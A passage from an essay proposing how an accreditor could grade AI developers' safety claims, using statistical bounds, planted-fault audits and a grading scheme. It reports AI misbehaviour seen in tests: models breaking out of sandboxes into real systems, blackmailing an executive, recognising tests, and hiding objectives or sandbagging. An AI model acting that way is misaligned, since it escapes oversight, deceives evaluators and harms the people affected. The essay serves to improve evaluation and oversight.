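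The claims developers make when they change their filters are harder to check. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the version of the model for general use, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 had. Anthropic says that the safeguards are equally robust, but the number of blocks can't show whether this is true. Suppose the old filter made 1,000 blocks, 900 of them on harmless requests. A 40% drop could mean that the new filter stopped blocking 400 harmless requests, or that it stopped blocking 340 harmless requests and 60 dangerous ones.

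An accreditor could tell these apart with fairly little effort by running the same secret set of attacks against both versions and asking biologists to judge a random sample of the requests that only the new filter allows.

The filters are also only one of several protections. Anthropic lists checks on who gets exemptions, rewards for people who report weaknesses, threat intelligence, rapid responses to new attacks, and security against theft of the model. In September the company said it had blocked several accounts that had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*. Outsiders can't tell from the number of blocked accounts how many others Anthropic missed, or which protection caught the ones it blocked.

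In the most useful study, several independent teams of biologists would attack the complete system over some weeks, adapting their methods as they went. They would then repeat the attacks with one protection switched off at a time, in a closed setting and with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous information. The accreditor could report how many expert hours the teams needed to get past the protections, which is a better guide to how the system would withstand a determined attacker than the percentage of attacks blocked.

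### "Misalignment risk is low"

This claim meets the fewest criteria, partly because "low" has no number attached. Anthropic called the risk "very low" until it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests, then changed the rating to "low". The company deserves credit for responding to evidence, but nobody outside it can tell how large the change was or what would move the rating to "moderate". METR complained in March that Anthropic had not specified what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would count against its claim.

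An accreditor could certify parts of the argument. For example, it could check what share of a company's internal AI use is monitored. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic's filing acknowledges gaps in this coverage. OpenAI has divided up a similar claim for an assessment by Apollo Research, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

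- Training did not encourage it.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about internal use concerns past events, so Apollo can search the records for attempts at subversion. The claim about detectability implies an error rate, which Apollo could measure by giving the monitors examples of subversion. The claim about training is the hardest to check, because researchers don't understand well how training produces a model's goals.

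A lack of known incidents is weaker evidence than it seems. METR wrote in March that its confidence about Opus 4.6 rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January. This happened during a test, so METR's statement about public use may still have been correct, but Anthropic had the incident in its records for about seven months without knowing it.

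To justify a grade above "insufficient evidence", researchers would have to run the same assessment on models with deliberately planted misalignment and count how many it detects. They would also need tests that models can't distinguish from real work.

### What zero failures can show

Developers often report that a model passed every trial of some test. The formula for the upper bound on an examiner's error rate, $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, applies here too, with $p$ as the failure rate and $n$ as the number of independent trials without a failure. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

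$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1.4 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so a developer that wants to claim 1% would need about 470 trials instead of 300. It must not keep testing until the bound is low enough to support its claim, which is one reason to fix the number of trials in advance.

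A clean test record may be weak evidence that a model is safe. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of one fictional scenario. Anthropic later reported no cases in the original test for several newer models. If a newer model showed no blackmail in 100 runs, its true rate in that scenario could still be 3%. Anthropic added that the newer models' prior knowledge of the test might have influenced the results.

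The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, that they are drawn from the situations in which people will use the system, and that the system doesn't change. AI tests often violate all three assumptions.

A developer might get its 300 trials by running 30 scenarios ten times each. If the model tends to do the same thing each time a scenario is repeated, the developer has only about 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 10%.

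Attackers look for weaknesses, so a filter that stops 300,000 known attacks may still fail nearly every time against a new one, which its inventor can quickly share with everybody. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of its cyber safeguards. To judge a claim like this, readers need to know how many skilled people looked, for how long, and with what help.

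Clean trials are also weaker evidence if the model recognises tests. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of them, only 30 of 300 clean trials show how it behaves in situations it doesn't recognise as tests, so the bound for those situations is again about 10%. If it recognises every test, the trials give no bound for them. Anthropic tested Mythos models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

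When the developer updates the model, strictly speaking, the count of clean trials goes back to zero. A computer can quickly rerun 300,000 automated prompts, but if each trial took an expert an hour, repeating them all would take about 150 working years.

### Testing the auditors

An accreditor can also test auditors by giving them a model with a known fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in its training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find the hidden aim without telling them what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the one that could only use the model from outside failed. Four teams are too few to give a success rate, but the result supports auditors who ask for deeper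 access.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions while others were harmless. A second team could not reliably tell them apart. Methods that used only the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate weaker ones.

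Including harmless models was important, because an auditor who calls every model a sandbagger would otherwise get a perfect score. A small amount of extra training on the task brought out the sandbaggers' hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was a poor way to identify sandbaggers. An accreditor assessing a capability threshold could still use this training, since the accreditor mainly needs to know what the model can do, not whether it was hiding the ability.

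Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest collection of planted faults so far, *AuditBench*. They made 56 models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some overt, and trained them not to confess. They had an AI agent investigate the models with different sets of tools and compared how often it succeeded with each. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation.

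How the researchers planted a behaviour greatly affected how hard it was to find. Behaviours learned from made-up documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and training the model more thoroughly not to confess made behaviours harder still to find. An accreditor could therefore make almost any auditor look good or bad by choosing how difficult the test is, and forensic laboratories have shown that a profession tends to prefer easy tests.

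A proficiency test for AI auditors could draw on all three experiments. The accreditor would give each auditor a mixture of faulty and harmless models without revealing how many were faulty, then publish the auditor's missed faults and false alarms for each type of fault. An auditor who found all of 20 planted faults could still miss 14% of similar ones. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models publicly, which helps research, but an accreditor would need a private set because auditors could practise on the public one. The accreditor could make the test blind by occasionally including a planted model in an ordinary audit.

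Searches of company records need the same kind of test. Anthropic first used an AI agent to help search about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three break-ins, but the search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others at least as serious. This result is reassuring, but by the formula above, a method that finds all four known incidents could still miss about half of similar ones. Adding a few hundred realistic fake incidents to the transcripts before the scan would give a much better estimate of the share it misses.

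The main limitation is that planted faults may differ from natural ones. Researchers know what fault they planted, but a fault that arises by accident may leave different traces or none. An auditor who fails this kind of test is probably not ready to certify anything, but one who passes may still miss the most important faults.

### A scheme for grading claims

The design below combines evidence from other professions with results from experiments on AI auditors, and nobody has tried it as a whole. The accreditor would grade individual claims and would never give a developer or a model an overall grade.

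| Grade | When it applies | Claims that would probably get it now |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Records show that the developer did what it claims, with exceptions listed | "We followed our framework", if the auditor can see the records |
| Supported within limits | Good studies support the claim under named conditions, with an upper bound on the failure rate | "Our filters block at least this share of these attacks" |
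| Insufficient evidence | Nobody has done a suitable study, or the result fits both answers | "Misalignment risk is low"; most claims to be below a threshold |
| Contradicted | Good studies count against the claim | "Our filters stop every attack" |

"Insufficient evidence" would be an ordinary grade and carry no penalty by itself. Otherwise developers would stop making honest claims about hard problems and submit only claims about easy ones. A regulator could still require a better grade for a particular activity.

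The process would have six steps.

1. The developer writes down the claim, the version of the system, the intended use and the outcome that would show the claim to be false.
2. Before testing, the accreditor publishes or seals a protocol that fixes the number of trials, the pass mark and how to count disputed results, such as runs in which the model cheats.
3. The accreditor assigns an auditor with a recent proficiency score for that type of fault, and pays from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment.
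4. A second auditor repeats a random sample of the work.
5. The accreditor publishes the grade, the confidence interval, and anything the auditor could not examine.
6. The grade expires on a fixed date or when the developer makes one of the changes listed in the certificate. The accreditor withdraws it sooner if a re-check fails or an incident contradicts the claim.

The re-checks could be fairly small. If an auditor invented 5% of its results and a second auditor could recognise an invented result when repeating it, the second auditor would have a 64% chance of finding at least one by repeating 20 results chosen at random. Repeating 60 would raise this to 95%.

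Deciding when a grade expires would take judgement, because different claims depend on different parts of a system. A new model affects whether a monitor can understand the model's reasoning, for example, but not whether engineers have cut a test environment off from the internet. Each certificate should therefore list the changes that end it. After a minor update, the auditor could repeat a small secret test and extend the grade briefly if the results still support it.

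The first three steps are probably the easiest place to start, since METR and Apollo already assess claims one by one. They would mainly need pass marks fixed in advance, a private set of faulty models, and someone other than the developer to choose them.

### Secrecy, expertise, speed and missing catastrophes

Developers will object that they can't reveal the evidence because attackers could use some of it and rivals could copy the rest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives these reasons for letting evaluators see private information and publish reasoned conclusions rather than the information itself. This arrangement is a reasonable compromise if the evaluators are free to publish unfavorable conclusions.

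Outside evaluators' terms vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the company's written report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Under newer terms, six METR employees have office space and internal access at Anthropic and can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are tighter in one respect: Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

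Redactions can still remove what readers most need. METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. When a grade depends on redacted evidence, a second auditor with the same access should check that evidence, and the certificate should state that readers can't check it themselves.

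A shortage of experts is harder to fix. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, placed staff inside the company, tested OpenAI's models and agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run. If METR's methods miss a problem, its assessments of both developers will miss it. Specialists may also have other business with the developers they examine. The interpretability company Goodfire is one of OpenAI's four assessors, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

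AI agents could do some of the repetitive work, as in *AuditBench*. They would need proficiency tests as well, since Anthropic warns in its filing that AI systems assigned to assess other models have misbehaved. An accreditor with few experts should probably grade only a handful of claims per developer, choosing the ones that would do the most damage if false.

The pace of model releases may be the most immediate practical problem. Apollo's team of six has four months at OpenAI. Between late July and early November 2026, Anthropic released Opus 5, Fable and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, and Fable and Mythos 5.2, so a carefully assessed model could be replaced several times in four months. The accreditor could spend most of its effort on things that change more slowly, such as test environments, monitoring coverage and the error rates of the test methods. A new model would carry the label "not yet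 graded" until the auditor had examined it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a developer may release a model with that label.

Nobody can check claims about catastrophes against outcomes, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Anthropic warns in its filing that insurers may be unable to write policies for them. Aviation regulators partly make up for a lack of crashes by studying near misses, and an AI accreditor could do the same with break-outs from test environments, successful attacks on filters and cases in which a model evaded a monitor. This evidence would be indirect in GRADE's sense, since nobody knows how many break-outs to expect per catastrophe, or whether any near misses would precede the most dangerous failure.

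An accreditor should therefore grade only the smaller claims that support a conclusion such as "the risk of catastrophe is low," publish those grades, and let named experts explain how they reason from the smaller claims to that conclusion.
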